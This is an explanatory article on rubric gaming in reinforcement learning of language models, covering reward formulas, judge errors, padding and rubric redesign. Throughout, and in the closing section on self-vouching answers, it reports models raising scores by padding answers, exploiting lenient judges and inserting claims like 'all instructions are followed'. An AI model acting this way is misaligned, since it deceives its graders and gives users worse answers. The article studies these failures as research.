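# Rubrics, rater guidelines and model specifications as targets that AI models can game

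## How written criteria become a training reward

In AI training, a rubric is a list of criteria, usually weighted, that a grader uses to score an answer. Developers also use two broader kinds of document. Rater guidelines tell human raters how to judge answers in general, and model specifications describe how a developer wants its model to behave. Training pushes a model towards answers that score well under these documents. Sometimes the model raises its score by meeting the written criteria in form while its answers get worse overall. This is called rubric gaming, and it is a kind of reward hacking, in which a model raises the measured reward while moving away from what the designers wanted to measure.

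A large language model is first pretrained to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of mostly human writing. It can then continue almost any document, but it has not yet been trained to answer questions well.

In reinforcement learning, a model, which researchers call the policy, writes an answer. A grader gives the answer a numerical score, the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. In mathematics and programming, the grader can be a simple program that checks the final result or runs tests.

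Most questions have answers that a program can't check, and for these developers use feedback training. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and the model being trained (the policy) is rewarded according to those predictions. A language model can also judge answers directly. Rubrics were introduced as a compromise between checking answers with a program and asking people which they prefer. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) set out what has become the standard method, partly because reward models trained on preferences tend to learn to favor length, formatting and the quirks of individual raters.

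### One criterion, from intention to policy

A medical rubric might include the criterion "advises the user to see a doctor". *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives a nearly identical example from its medical rubrics.

The criterion starts as a physician's intention to get people with worrying symptoms to care in time without sending everyone with a cold to a clinic. The seven-word written version leaves out how urgently to seek care, which doctor to see, and when a visit is pointless. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, trace much of the trouble with rubrics to this sort of gap, because criteria usually state what to evaluate but not how. Physicians don't always write the criteria, either. Gunjal and colleagues had language models write their training rubrics from a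 reference answer, asking for 7 to 20 items per question, each clear enough for a non-expert to check. Anything missing from the reference answer was unlikely to reach the rubric.

Next, a judge (a language model that acts as grader) receives the question, the answer and the criterion, and returns yes or no. For "You may want to get that looked at if it continues", it could return either. A firm instruction in the opening line and a stock sentence at the bottom both count as yes. The judge's instructions also change what a criterion requires. The grading prompt of Mahmoud and colleagues contains a rule that if a criterion includes "such as", "for example" or "including", an answer need not cover every example. Under that rule, an answer that mentions only fainting can earn full credit for "advises seeing a doctor about warning signs such as chest pain, fainting or breathlessness". Sometimes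 the judge also gives credit for a criterion that the answer does not meet, which is grader error.

The verdicts then become a number. In the basic version the reward is the total weight of the criteria that the judge marked as met, divided by the total weight of all the criteria:

$$r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j \, c_j(x, y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here x is the question, y the answer, w_j the weight of criterion j, and c_j is 1 if the judge marks the criterion as met and 0 if not. Dividing by the total keeps scores comparable between questions with long rubrics and questions with short ones. Gunjal and colleagues gave "essential" criteria a weight of 1.0, "important" ones 0.7 and "optional" ones 0.3. Suppose someone writes that their chest has felt tight on the stairs all week, and the rubric has three items:

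| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises the user to see a doctor | 1.0 | met | not met |
| Names two signs that call for emergency care | 0.7 | not met | met |
| Uses plain language | 0.3 | not met | met |
| **Reward** | | 1.0 / 2.0 = **0.5** | (0.7 + 0.3) / 2.0 = **0.5** |

Answer A tells the user to see a doctor but does nothing else on the list. Answer B explains the danger signs clearly but never mentions a doctor. The training algorithm receives a score of 0.5 for both, although the answers arguably have different consequences for the person on the stairs.

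Finally, the score is used to update the policy. Gunjal and colleagues did this with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each question, the policy writes 16 answers, the judge scores them all, and the algorithm makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. Only differences within the group affect the update, so if all 16 answers recommend a doctor, the criterion adds the same amount to every score and has no effect. If only four do, the criterion puts those four 0.5 ahead of the rest under the rubric above. The update then also favours everything else in those answers, including padding and mistakes, because each answer gets a single score that isn't tied to any part of it. In one medical run by Mahmoud and colleagues, the rate at which answers met safety-disclaimer criteria like this one rose from 25.6% to 60.4%, while judges without the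 rubric rated the answers' safety slightly lower than before.

### How well the method works

Rubrics can still be useful as rewards. Gunjal and colleagues trained a fairly small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions with several kinds of reward. Training with rubrics beat training on a judge's 1-to-10 rating alone by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the advantage was up to 7%. The strongest variant overall showed the judge the whole rubric and asked for one overall rating instead of using the weighted sum. A fixed list of four generic criteria (correct, complete, concise, useful) did worse than rubrics written for each question.

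The HealthBench figure may overstate the improvement. GPT-4o-mini assigned both the training rewards and the final scores, and the test itself uses rubrics, so a policy that had only learned to write answers GPT-4o-mini scores highly would also do well. The multiple-choice result largely avoids this problem because each answer is either right or wrong. The gain on that test was much smaller but still present.

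Who writes the rubric seems to matter less than whether the writer has a reference answer. On a 1,000-question subset of HealthBench, policies trained on physicians' rubrics scored 34.8%. Policies trained on model-written rubrics scored 35.9% if the writing model had seen a reference answer and 32.0% if it had not. Removing "pitfall" criteria, which are meant to catch common errors, left the score unchanged at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that models are poor at anticipating how answers go wrong when they write rubrics. If so, the reward would mostly measure what answers include.

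### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A rubric score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something that nobody can measure directly. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, distinguish the true objective r\*, which the designers care about but never observe, from the proxy r̃, which the training algorithm uses. Reward hacking occurs when optimisation shifts the policy towards answers that raise r̃ and lower r\*.

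The two can agree well at the start. Before training, an answer that recommends a doctor is probably more careful than one that doesn't, so the criterion favours careful answers. Training then rewards the recommendation itself. Once nearly every answer includes it, the criterion no longer separates careful answers from careless ones. Wang and colleagues add that strong optimisation drives the policy towards answers of a kind rare in the data used to build the evaluator, where a learned proxy is least reliable. They also stress that any such score sorts answers into large classes with equal reward, as with answers A and B above, and the policy will tend to settle on whichever answer in a class is easiest to produce.

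### Rubrics, rater guidelines and model specifications

The criterion about doctors could appear in any of the three kinds of document, and its readers would differ each time.

When a rubric is written for a single prompt, the grader sees it but the policy normally does not. In the training runs of Mahmoud and colleagues, for example, the policy received only the user's message. Some research rubrics are public, including the two training sets that Gunjal and colleagues released. Commercial practice is harder to see. Shan and Shao find signs of rubric-like criteria in the technical reports for Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, but the criteria are often only partly documented.

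Rater guidelines are written for people and cover a whole class of judgments, so raters have to apply them to cases the writers never saw. Google publishes the guidelines for its search raters, but outsiders often have to guess what chatbot raters are given. When OpenAI released its model specification, the newsletter Interconnects, in *OpenAI's Model (behavior) Spec, RLHF transparency, personalization questions*, supposed that the training team had long had a similar document and had probably used it to collect RLHF data. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) gives this conjecture some support, since it describes the first public draft, of 8 May 2024, as reflecting documentation already in use at the company.

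A model specification covers the model's conduct as a whole. The two best-known ones are public and have different intended readers. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the primary audience for its specification is human: staff, users, developers, researchers and policymakers. OpenAI keeps revising the text, and reorganised it around five values in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (29 October 2026). Anthropic wrote its specification, which it calls a constitution, primarily for its model Claude, and lets anyone reuse it for any purpose.

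Shan and Shao treat a constitution and a rubric as the same kind of object, except that a constitution sets out what matters before anyone asks a question and a rubric sets out what matters once someone has asked one. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, use both to test OpenAI's models, but not to train them. In one case, a developer has told the model to reply with a single haiku whatever happens, and the user asks for three. The grader receives the entire Model Spec and a short rubric for that conversation, under which only a single haiku complies. Guo and Wolfe write that the Spec alone should be enough in theory, but that in practice the short rubric made grading more accurate.

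### Three ways to come to fit a criterion

A policy whose answers reliably include advice to see a doctor may never have seen the instruction to give it. When the policy is trained on reward alone, it generates varied answers, and training reinforces those that happen to include the advice. The policy then learns about the criterion only through the judge's verdicts, so the judge's mistakes affect what it learns.

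The policy can also read the criterion in its prompt. In a side measurement, Mahmoud and colleagues showed the model the rubric and told it to follow it closely while staying truthful. On medical questions, a panel of three strong judges scored the untrained base model at 0.75 with the rubric and 0.25 without it. Hundreds of rounds of training on reward alone, with the weaker of two graders, never lifted the policy above 0.38 on the same scale. But a rubric for one question gives away much of the answer, so the higher score shows little about whether the model understands graders. About half the weight in these rubrics was on specific assertions, such as a particular fact about blood plasma in pregnancy, which the model could simply repeat.

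The policy may also have read about the criterion earlier, in training documents. Developers sometimes arrange this. Anthropic uses Claude both to generate material that helps later models learn the constitution and to rank possible responses, so the same document influences what models read and how they are graded. Anthropic's alignment blog describes training on machine-written documents about the constitution that resemble ordinary pretraining text. This exposure can also happen unplanned, since published specifications and guidelines are on the open web, where pretraining data comes from. Experiments on documents about graders can test how much such reading changes behaviour. The model gains only general knowledge from it, and may have learned that graders favour referrals to a doctor but not which facts will earn credit on a particular question.

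### The rulebook and the reader

Human raters are influenced by more than the guidelines. Persuadability is people's general tendency to be won over by features such as confidence, fluency or flattery, regardless of the merits of what they are reading. Wang and colleagues note that RLHF exploits such features, including an authoritative tone and tidy formatting, because they consistently won approval from human raters. This can happen even if the guidelines never mention tone. A policy trained on human ratings can learn both the written rules and the raters' biases, and the reward does not distinguish between them.

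A model could in principle have read every public guideline and specification and still know nothing about what sways people. It would know to recommend a doctor, and perhaps where to put the recommendation so that a grader finds it, but not that a warm, assured paragraph can make a rater overlook a wrong dose. Knowing the written criteria might still be enough to exploit graders. If it is, publishing guidelines and specifications gives models much of what they need to game them, and keeping models ignorant of human psychology would offer little protection.

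The question is hard to test on real models because pretraining on human writing teaches them both. Joe Carlsmith, who helped write Claude's constitution, argued in a talk at Yale Law School in March 2026 that models are already very good at predicting what a human would do in a given situation. If he is right, experimenters will have to build a model that has learned only the rulebook if they want to study one.

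## Why a rubric score can rise while answers get worse

In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, the policy's score rose while its answers got worse, even though the policy never saw the rubric. This can happen when the judge credits criteria that the answer does not meet. It can also happen when the judge marks every criterion correctly, if the answer gets worse in ways that the rubric ignores or underweights. A better judge would fix only the first problem, so the researchers measured the two separately.

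### A weak judge, a strong judge and a panel

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B in four separate runs, two on about 12,500 medical questions and two on about 19,800 science questions. In each field, one run used a weak judge and the other used a strong judge. Everything else about the training was identical. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a large collection that language models generated.

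To choose the judges, the researchers had several candidates mark answers to 2,000 questions and compared the marks with the majority verdict of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, three of the strongest models then available. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with that panel on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. Most of its errors were in giving too much credit. In science, it gave credit that the panel refused on 19.8% of criteria and refused credit that the panel gave on only 4.4%. The strong judge, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel on 92.1% of criteria in both fields. It costs much more to run, which helps explain why weak judges are still common.

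The panel re-marked the policy's answers after training and gave no rewards during it. It used the same rubrics and formula, so any gap between the training score and the panel's score comes from differences in marking.

The panel is a stand-in for experts, so Mahmoud and colleagues compared its members' grades with about 3,200 pass-or-fail labels from experts in each field. They used macro-F1, which averages how well a grader identifies passes and how well it identifies failures, with 100 as a perfect score. The panel's members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. The strong judge did about as well, and the weak judge scored three to seven points lower. That gap was small on these answers, which nobody had optimised to score well with any of the graders, but it mattered much more during training.

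### How much of the new credit was wrong

To track the marking errors, Mahmoud and colleagues tested the policy on 300 questions every 25 training steps and looked only at criteria for which it had just gained credit. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of that new credit which all three panel members reject:

$$E_t = \frac{\sum w \, n_t \, u_t}{\sum w \, n_t}$$

Both sums run over every criterion of every test question, and w is the criterion's weight. At checkpoint t, n is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion but did not credit it at the previous checkpoint, and u is 1 if every panel member says the answer fails that criterion. If the policy gains credit for ten equally weighted criteria and the panel unanimously rejects four of them, the rate is 40%.

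The rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science under the weak judge. Under the strong judge it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The rates for larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, also started near 39% in medicine under the weak judge and rose by about 25 points.

These figures are conservative in one respect, since a case is left out of the count if even one panel member sides with the training judge. The formula covers only the credit gained since the last checkpoint, so a rate of 65% does not mean that two-thirds of the policy's whole score was false. Some increase in the rate would be unsurprising even in a healthy run, because errors make up more of the new credit as the policy runs out of criteria it can actually meet.

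The policy trained with the weak judge eventually got worse on other measures. Its medical score from the panel fell from a peak of 0.38 to 0.36, while the training judge's score was still at or near its peak when training ended. On HealthBench, which uses physician-written rubrics, the policy improved from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 31.9% and kept nearly all of that gain.

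Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 wrongly credited criteria from the four runs. They had GPT-5.4 describe how the training judge had failed in each case, then sorted the descriptions into three groups of similar size:

| Error | Share | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a compound criterion counts as the whole | 36.0% | The criterion requires two emergency signs; the answer names one |
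| The judge counts something unstated as stated | 34.6% | The answer describes heart disease at length, and the judge infers advice to see a doctor |
| The judge matches too loosely | 29.4% | The criterion requires a visit today; the answer recommends regular check-ups |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the errors reflect general limits of rubric checking by language models, rather than the blind spots of one model. OpenAI models did all the labelling, which could have made the two judges look more alike than they are. The policy could mislead the judges by writing something close enough to the criterion, without using tricks such as self-praise.

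Having three frontier models re-mark every checkpoint is expensive, so the team also looked for a warning sign that needs no outside judge. At each checkpoint they put the rubric in the policy's prompt and sampled ten answers per question. They then calculated how probable the policy found those same answers with and without the rubric in front of it:

$$\Delta^{(t)} = \text{average of } \left[\ell^{\text{prompt}} - \ell^{\text{cond}}\right]$$

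The two terms are the average log-probabilities per token without the rubric and with it. The difference, which they call the self-internalization gap, starts below zero and approaches zero as the policy learns to write, without the rubric, the kind of answer it would write with it. Within each run, the gap followed the panel's score closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score. Under the weak judges, it therefore gave a usable signal to stop training, which the training score never did. But the gap compares the policy with answers written to fit the rubric, so it will close even if those answers are poor.

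### Better marking, worse answers

The study's central result comes from the medical run with the strong judge, where marking errors were comparatively rare. The panel of three models compared the final trained policy's answers with the untrained model's on 500 questions. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric. Both methods produced a winner on 432 questions, and on 304 of these the trained policy won with the rubric and lost without it.

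Without the rubric, the judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Untrained model | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The answers covered more but were worse in every other respect, especially length and padding. Using a strong judge in training reduced the fall in overall quality from about 2.3 points to about 1 in medicine, and from about 1.7 to 0.3 in science. But even in the science run, the trained policy won only 37.6% of comparisons judged without the rubric.

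Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) later found the same reversal in *Eat Your Precision*, where they trained the same model on the same rubric collection with a newer judge. When their evaluator compared answers without the rubric, it preferred the trained policy to the untrained model in only 3.1% of medical comparisons and 38.6% of science ones. The average medical answer had grown from about 2,400 characters to about 9,200. In one example, someone asks whether allergies cause coughing and what medicine might help. The policy gives a reasonable answer and signs off as "Qwen". It then adds a list of emergency signs, signs off again, explains allergies from the beginning, and gives two more lists of medicines. The full reply recommends the antihistamine cetirizine four times.

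The percentages depend on what the judges were told, even though a reader might well agree with them about that answer. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the judge working without a rubric to rate five qualities, including conciseness and relevance, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter answer with none. These instructions are sensible for medicine, but they amount to a short rubric that a padded answer is bound to fail. Ryu and colleagues used the same instructions, then tried a different set on several of their own improved policies. One of these policies won 14.3% of comparisons under the first set and 65.2% under the second. They did not repeat the check for the standard rubric reward, so we don't know how far its results would shift. The padding and the direction of the change are well supported, but a figure like 78.4% applies only to one set of instructions.

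### Rubrics mostly reward what an answer contains

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the reversal to what the rubrics reward. They sorted 12,956 criteria from 500 medical rubrics into two classes. Presence-based criteria give credit for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. Absence-based criteria give credit for avoiding a fault, such as a false statement or an invented eligibility rule. Presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence-based criteria 8.6%, with the rest unclassified.

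They attribute this imbalance to the way rubrics are written. Someone who knows the subject can list the facts a good answer should include, but it is much harder to list in advance every way an answer might mislead, ramble or sound too certain. As a result, most of those faults don't lower the policy's score.

The policy's scores changed as this account predicts. The share of presence-based criteria it met, by weight, rose from 27.6% before training to 42.5% afterwards, while the share of absence-based criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its score rose by 23.4 points on criteria that only required the answer to mention a topic, but by 12.5 points on criteria that required specific assertions, which are harder to satisfy by accident.

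Answers also nearly tripled in length. Mahmoud and colleagues compared only answers to the same question across checkpoints, because hard questions have both lower scores and more errors, which would otherwise hide the pattern. As answers met more presence-based criteria, they became longer (a correlation of 0.53) and contained more factual claims (0.44), including more incorrect ones (0.20). The proportion of incorrect claims barely changed with the score (−0.01). This suggests that much of the decline in accuracy came from longer answers containing more claims, and therefore more mistakes, at a roughly constant error rate.

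All this evidence is correlational. The team did not train a policy on a more balanced rubric to see whether the padding disappeared, and they ran each configuration only once. No doctor compared the two sets of answers, and the panels with and without the rubric both consisted of language models, which may share faults with one another and with the training judges.

Their HealthBench results support the account less than they might seem to. HealthBench rubrics are more balanced, with 76.1% of the weight on presence and 22.5% on absence, and the policy's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points on HealthBench questions. Mahmoud and colleagues describe the smaller effects as consistent with the better balance. But the policy never trained on those rubrics, so their balance could explain only why judges with and without the rubric disagreed less often, not why the policy's answers worsened less.

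In tests by Ryu and colleagues, giving faults more weight helped but did not come close to restoring the untrained model's quality. Raising the weight of the absence-based criteria already in the medical rubrics lifted the trained policy's win rate from 3.1% to 8.5%. Adding two general criteria instead, one against padding and one against factual errors, lifted it to 4.3%. A reward that also measured what share of the answer was necessary and correct reached a win rate of 68.0%.

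The total score can also rise while answers get worse on a criterion the rubric includes. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) trained a model on chat rubrics and tracked its score on the criteria that asked for conciseness. That score fell steadily while the total kept rising. The model was adding redundant material, which lost it points for conciseness but gained it more on other criteria.

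### The case against adding up criteria

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) attributes the problem mainly to how rubric points are totaled. Under the usual formula, points from one criterion can replace points from any other. A model that gets the critical medical decision wrong can therefore recover the lost points by adding unrequested advice.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) pointed out in May that a weighted sum lets good performance on extra criteria offset failure on essential ones. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) says that, with equal weights, several minor criteria can together outweigh an essential one. Even carefully chosen weights can mislead. According to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026), a judge may separate good answers from bad ones more sharply on some criteria than on others, so criteria with equal weights contribute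 unequal gains. That paper still described adding or averaging criterion scores as the default in November.

The September study trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on medical rubrics and scored it in two ways. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's criteria for each question, the kind of number researchers usually report. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of HealthBench criteria that physicians had agreed on and that weren't used in training. They cover whether the answer makes the right decision for the particular person, for instance whether it states an emergency referral clearly. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, graded the answers for both scores.

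Averaged over three training runs, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 and appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In a repeat of the runs with more frequent measurements, most of the drop came early, with appropriateness falling from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 of 300 steps.

Some of the clearest failures were on the shortest questions. One user wrote only "My baby has a fever." Of the two physician criteria that applied, one required suitable urgency without alarm or excess text, and the other required the model either to find out the missing details or to give advice for the likely situations. The trained policy's 10,890-character reply met neither.

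The policy's score on MedQA, a multiple-choice exam that needs no judge, fell only from 65.2 to 62.6, so a loss of medical knowledge does not fully explain the change. Most of the change was in how the policy wrote free-form answers, which is what the reward had trained.

### Ten criteria and two answers

Suppose the rubric for the earlier example, the person whose chest has felt tight on the stairs all week, now has ten criteria of equal weight. Three concern triage: recognising a possible heart problem, telling the person to be seen today, and saying when to call an ambulance. Three concern tests a doctor might order, and four concern general advice such as rest and diet.

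Answer A gets the triage completely right and includes one piece of advice. Answer B covers most things but never says the person should be seen today.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Triage (3 criteria) | 3 met | 2 met |
| Tests (3 criteria) | 0 met | 2 met |
| Advice (4 criteria) | 1 met | 3 met |
| **Score by simple addition** | **0.4** | **0.7** |
| **Score if each group must hold whole** | **0.3** | **0** |

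B scores much higher than A under simple addition. The other method gives credit for a group of criteria only if the answer meets all of them, and that credit equals their combined weight. Under this method, A scores 0.3 for triage, while B scores zero because it misses at least one criterion in every group.

If B adds the one item of advice it lacked, its advice group is complete and worth 0.4, so B beats A again, by 0.4 to 0.3, even though it still does not tell the person to be seen today. Grouping stops points for one item from making up for a missing item in the same group, but the group scores are still added together, so points from one group can make up for points missing from another.

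*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* derives what each formula encourages. Let p_i be the probability that the policy meets criterion i. Under simple addition, the expected reward grows with p_i at a fixed rate, the criterion's share of the total weight, which in this example is 0.1 for every item. A reminder to drink water adds as much as a correct triage decision and is far easier to produce. With grouping, and assuming that the criteria are independent, the rate becomes

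$$\frac{\tilde w_k}{\text{total weight}} \times \prod_{\text{others } j \text{ in } I_k} p_j$$

where I_k is the group that contains the criterion and w̃_k is the weight of that group. The product means that a criterion is worth little while the policy usually fails the rest of its group, and a great deal when the rest is nearly certain.

This removes the reward for scattered fragments, but it may not direct the policy to the group that matters most. Suppose the policy meets each of the other two triage criteria half the time. Meeting the third then adds 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.075, to the expected score. If the policy meets each of three easy advice criteria 90% of the time, meeting the fourth adds 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.29. The policy gains more by finishing the easy group, as B did.

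### Testing the reward before training

A reward that encourages padding should be detectable without training anything. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* took the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions, edited them to imitate the trained policies, and measured how the reward changed, in points out of 100. It tested three rewards: the ordinary sum, the same criteria grouped with their wording unchanged, and ProRubric, the paper's own method, which groups the criteria and rewrites each group.

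| Edit to the answer | Simple addition | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

When rubric points were simply added up, adding a medical term raised an answer's score by far more than noise, which was measured by paraphrasing the answer. Deleting the most important advice lowered the score by no more than noise. An answer that lost its key recommendation and gained a medical term would usually have scored higher, and one that sent the person for an unnecessary and risky test would have lost no points.

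Grouping removed the gain from naming things, but it barely penalized deleting advice, the failure that the argument against adding up points is mainly about. A likely reason is that the untrained model rarely completed a whole group, and deleting a sentence from a group that had already failed could not lower its score further. The rewritten groups penalized deletions somewhat more, but the penalty was still small.

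### Changing one thing at a time

The study then trained policies on variants of the reward, the kind of intervention that Mahmoud and colleagues had named as the next step. This gives stronger evidence than a correlation would.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Simple addition | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
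| Addition, lower length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Addition, critical criteria weighted more | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness and also increased coverage. Cutting the answers' length by 42% recovered almost none of it. Tripling the weight of critical criteria, and reducing or reversing the weight of formatting, duplicate and needless-test criteria, had no benefit.

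A weakness of the length control is that the shortened answers, at 6,800 characters, were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's. The test therefore shows that a moderate cut is not enough, but not that length is harmless. The researchers also tried a penalty that keeps the policy close to the original model. With the penalty at its strongest setting, simple addition produced answers of 4,100 characters and an appropriateness score of 49.3, but coverage reached only 28.4. They interpreted this as a sign that the policy had almost stopped learning. The short answers and high appropriateness fit that interpretation, but would also fit a larger role for length than the researchers allow.

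Two other models also marked the answers, to check whether the results depended on the judge. All three sets of marks showed that appropriateness fell under simple addition and that ProRubric recovered part of the loss, but the amounts differed considerably. DeepSeek-V4-Pro recorded a fall of 28.1 points, while a model from the same family as the training judge recorded a fall of only 8.2. Where DeepSeek-V4-Pro did not accept the trained policy's answers on a physician criterion, the model from the training judge's family accepted them nearly half the time, compared with about a quarter for the untrained model's answers. The policy may therefore have learned to write what one family of judges accepts, in which case part of the apparent collapse is the marking problem again. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is probably the better guide, since it agreed with physicians on HealthBench labels almost as much as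 physicians agreed with one another on average (0.62 against 0.65).

Additive rubrics can still be useful for some purposes. When the researchers fine-tuned the same model on ready-made answers from RubricHub, each the highest-scoring of six samples, appropriateness rose to 66.3. Picking the best of six optimizes for the score much less strongly than hundreds of rounds of reinforcement learning, which may be why the scores did no harm there.

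The same difference in pressure may explain a result that seems to contradict the paper. *From Structure to Validity* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) kept the criteria fixed and compared several ways of combining the scores when a judge chooses the better of two answers. Accuracy hardly changed. With one judge, it was 73.2% for a flat weighted list and 72.2% to 72.6% for the alternatives. But Qian and colleagues scored existing answers. Two formulas can agree on nearly all ordinary answers and still differ on unusual ones, and training pushes a policy strongly toward those.

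### What the repair leaves undone

ProRubric has a language model sort each checklist into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical consultation. The model rewrites each group as a short description ending with a failure clause, a sentence stating what makes an answer fail that stage regardless of its other content. The judge then returns one verdict per group. On the question about the feverish baby, the resulting policy wrote 5,277 characters and met both physician criteria.

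However, its average appropriateness was 36.8, still 17 points below the untrained model's, and its answers were more than three times as long. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the remaining gap to the fact that the method still adds the groups' scores together. In one of the paper's examples, a patient has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, and the method turns 32 criteria into four groups with a total weight of 233. Recognising the emergency has a weight of 59, and explaining the possible causes has a weight of 118. An answer that failed to send the patient for urgent care could therefore still earn up to 75% of the reward.

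Requiring every criterion in a group to hold may not be what helped, either. Asking the judge for one overall rating of the answer, with the original checklist in view but no groups, worked equally well. A version of ProRubric that gave partial credit for each group also did as well. The successful versions are alike in that none of them scored each criterion separately and added up the results. Gunjal and colleagues had also found the single overall rating to be their strongest variant, before anyone had offered this explanation.

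A further experiment supports Mahmoud and colleagues' missing-criteria explanation. The September team added one fixed criterion to every checklist, which required the policy to answer the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. With scores still simply added together, appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as with grouping, and coverage did not fall. Adding the same criterion to ProRubric raised appropriateness from 36.8 to 43.1.

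The new criterion measures something close to what the physician criteria measure, so some improvement was to be expected. It also carried between a fifth and a half as much weight as all the original criteria combined. That may be why it helped more than the two general criteria that Ryu and colleagues added, although the two studies used different judges and different measures of quality. The experiments suggest that rubrics omit important faults and that adding up the scores for each criterion makes those omissions easier to exploit. Fixing both problems helped more than fixing either one alone, but did not return appropriateness to its starting level.

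The size of the problem also depends on the subject. Measured on the same general criteria, training with simple addition lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in everyday dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in creative and practical writing. Part of the difference comes from how easily a policy can meet the criteria just by mentioning things. Science rubrics often require a derivation, and merely naming an item left the reward unchanged in 195 of 300 tests. But adding correct, unrequested material raised the reward in all four fields, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* does not explain why appropriateness still rose in writing.

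In science, it is unclear whether the answers got worse. Without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained policy's science answers in 262 of 300 comparisons. On the same answers, GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 151 comparisons and the trained policy in only 15, with no settled preference in the rest. The answers had become more complete but less focused, and the two judges disagreed about whether that made them better overall.

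## What language-model judges credit by mistake

In the cases Mahmoud and colleagues catalogued, judges wrongly credited answers that met part of a criterion, implied it or loosely matched it. Language-model judges can also give credit for features that have no bearing on the criterion, because they have preferences that no rubric states, such as for confident self-assessment or a friendly closing line. If answers with such a feature score slightly higher, training makes the feature more common, even if nobody meant to reward it.

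### Answers that vouch for themselves

Some of the clearest cases come from developers who ran into the problem while training a model for other reasons. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes training Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow long, complicated instructions. The reward was 1 if the judge marked every criterion as met and 0 otherwise. In early experiments, the model began adding lines such as "all instructions are followed" and "this is a perfect response that meets all requirements!", which misled the judge into giving high scores.

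In one example, a user asks for an invitation to a four-year-old's dragon-themed party, with only five exclamation marks. The policy writes the invitation, counts its exclamation marks, announces a rewrite to meet the limit, and then restarts the whole invitation four times. In another, a teacher asks for number jokes for a kindergarten class. After each joke, the policy explains in brackets which of the teacher's requirements the joke meets.

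The researchers made two fixes. They fine-tuned the judge on verdicts from human experts, which raised its agreement with people from 0.515 to 0.728 on the F1 scale, where 1 is perfect. They also added two criteria to every rubric, one requiring a clean answer without artifacts such as long self-evaluations and the other requiring an answer that doesn't break off mid-sentence. They report that the added criteria fully solved the problem in their experiments, but they based this on reading sample answers, not on counts. The policy trained with the better judge wrote a single, tidy party invitation.

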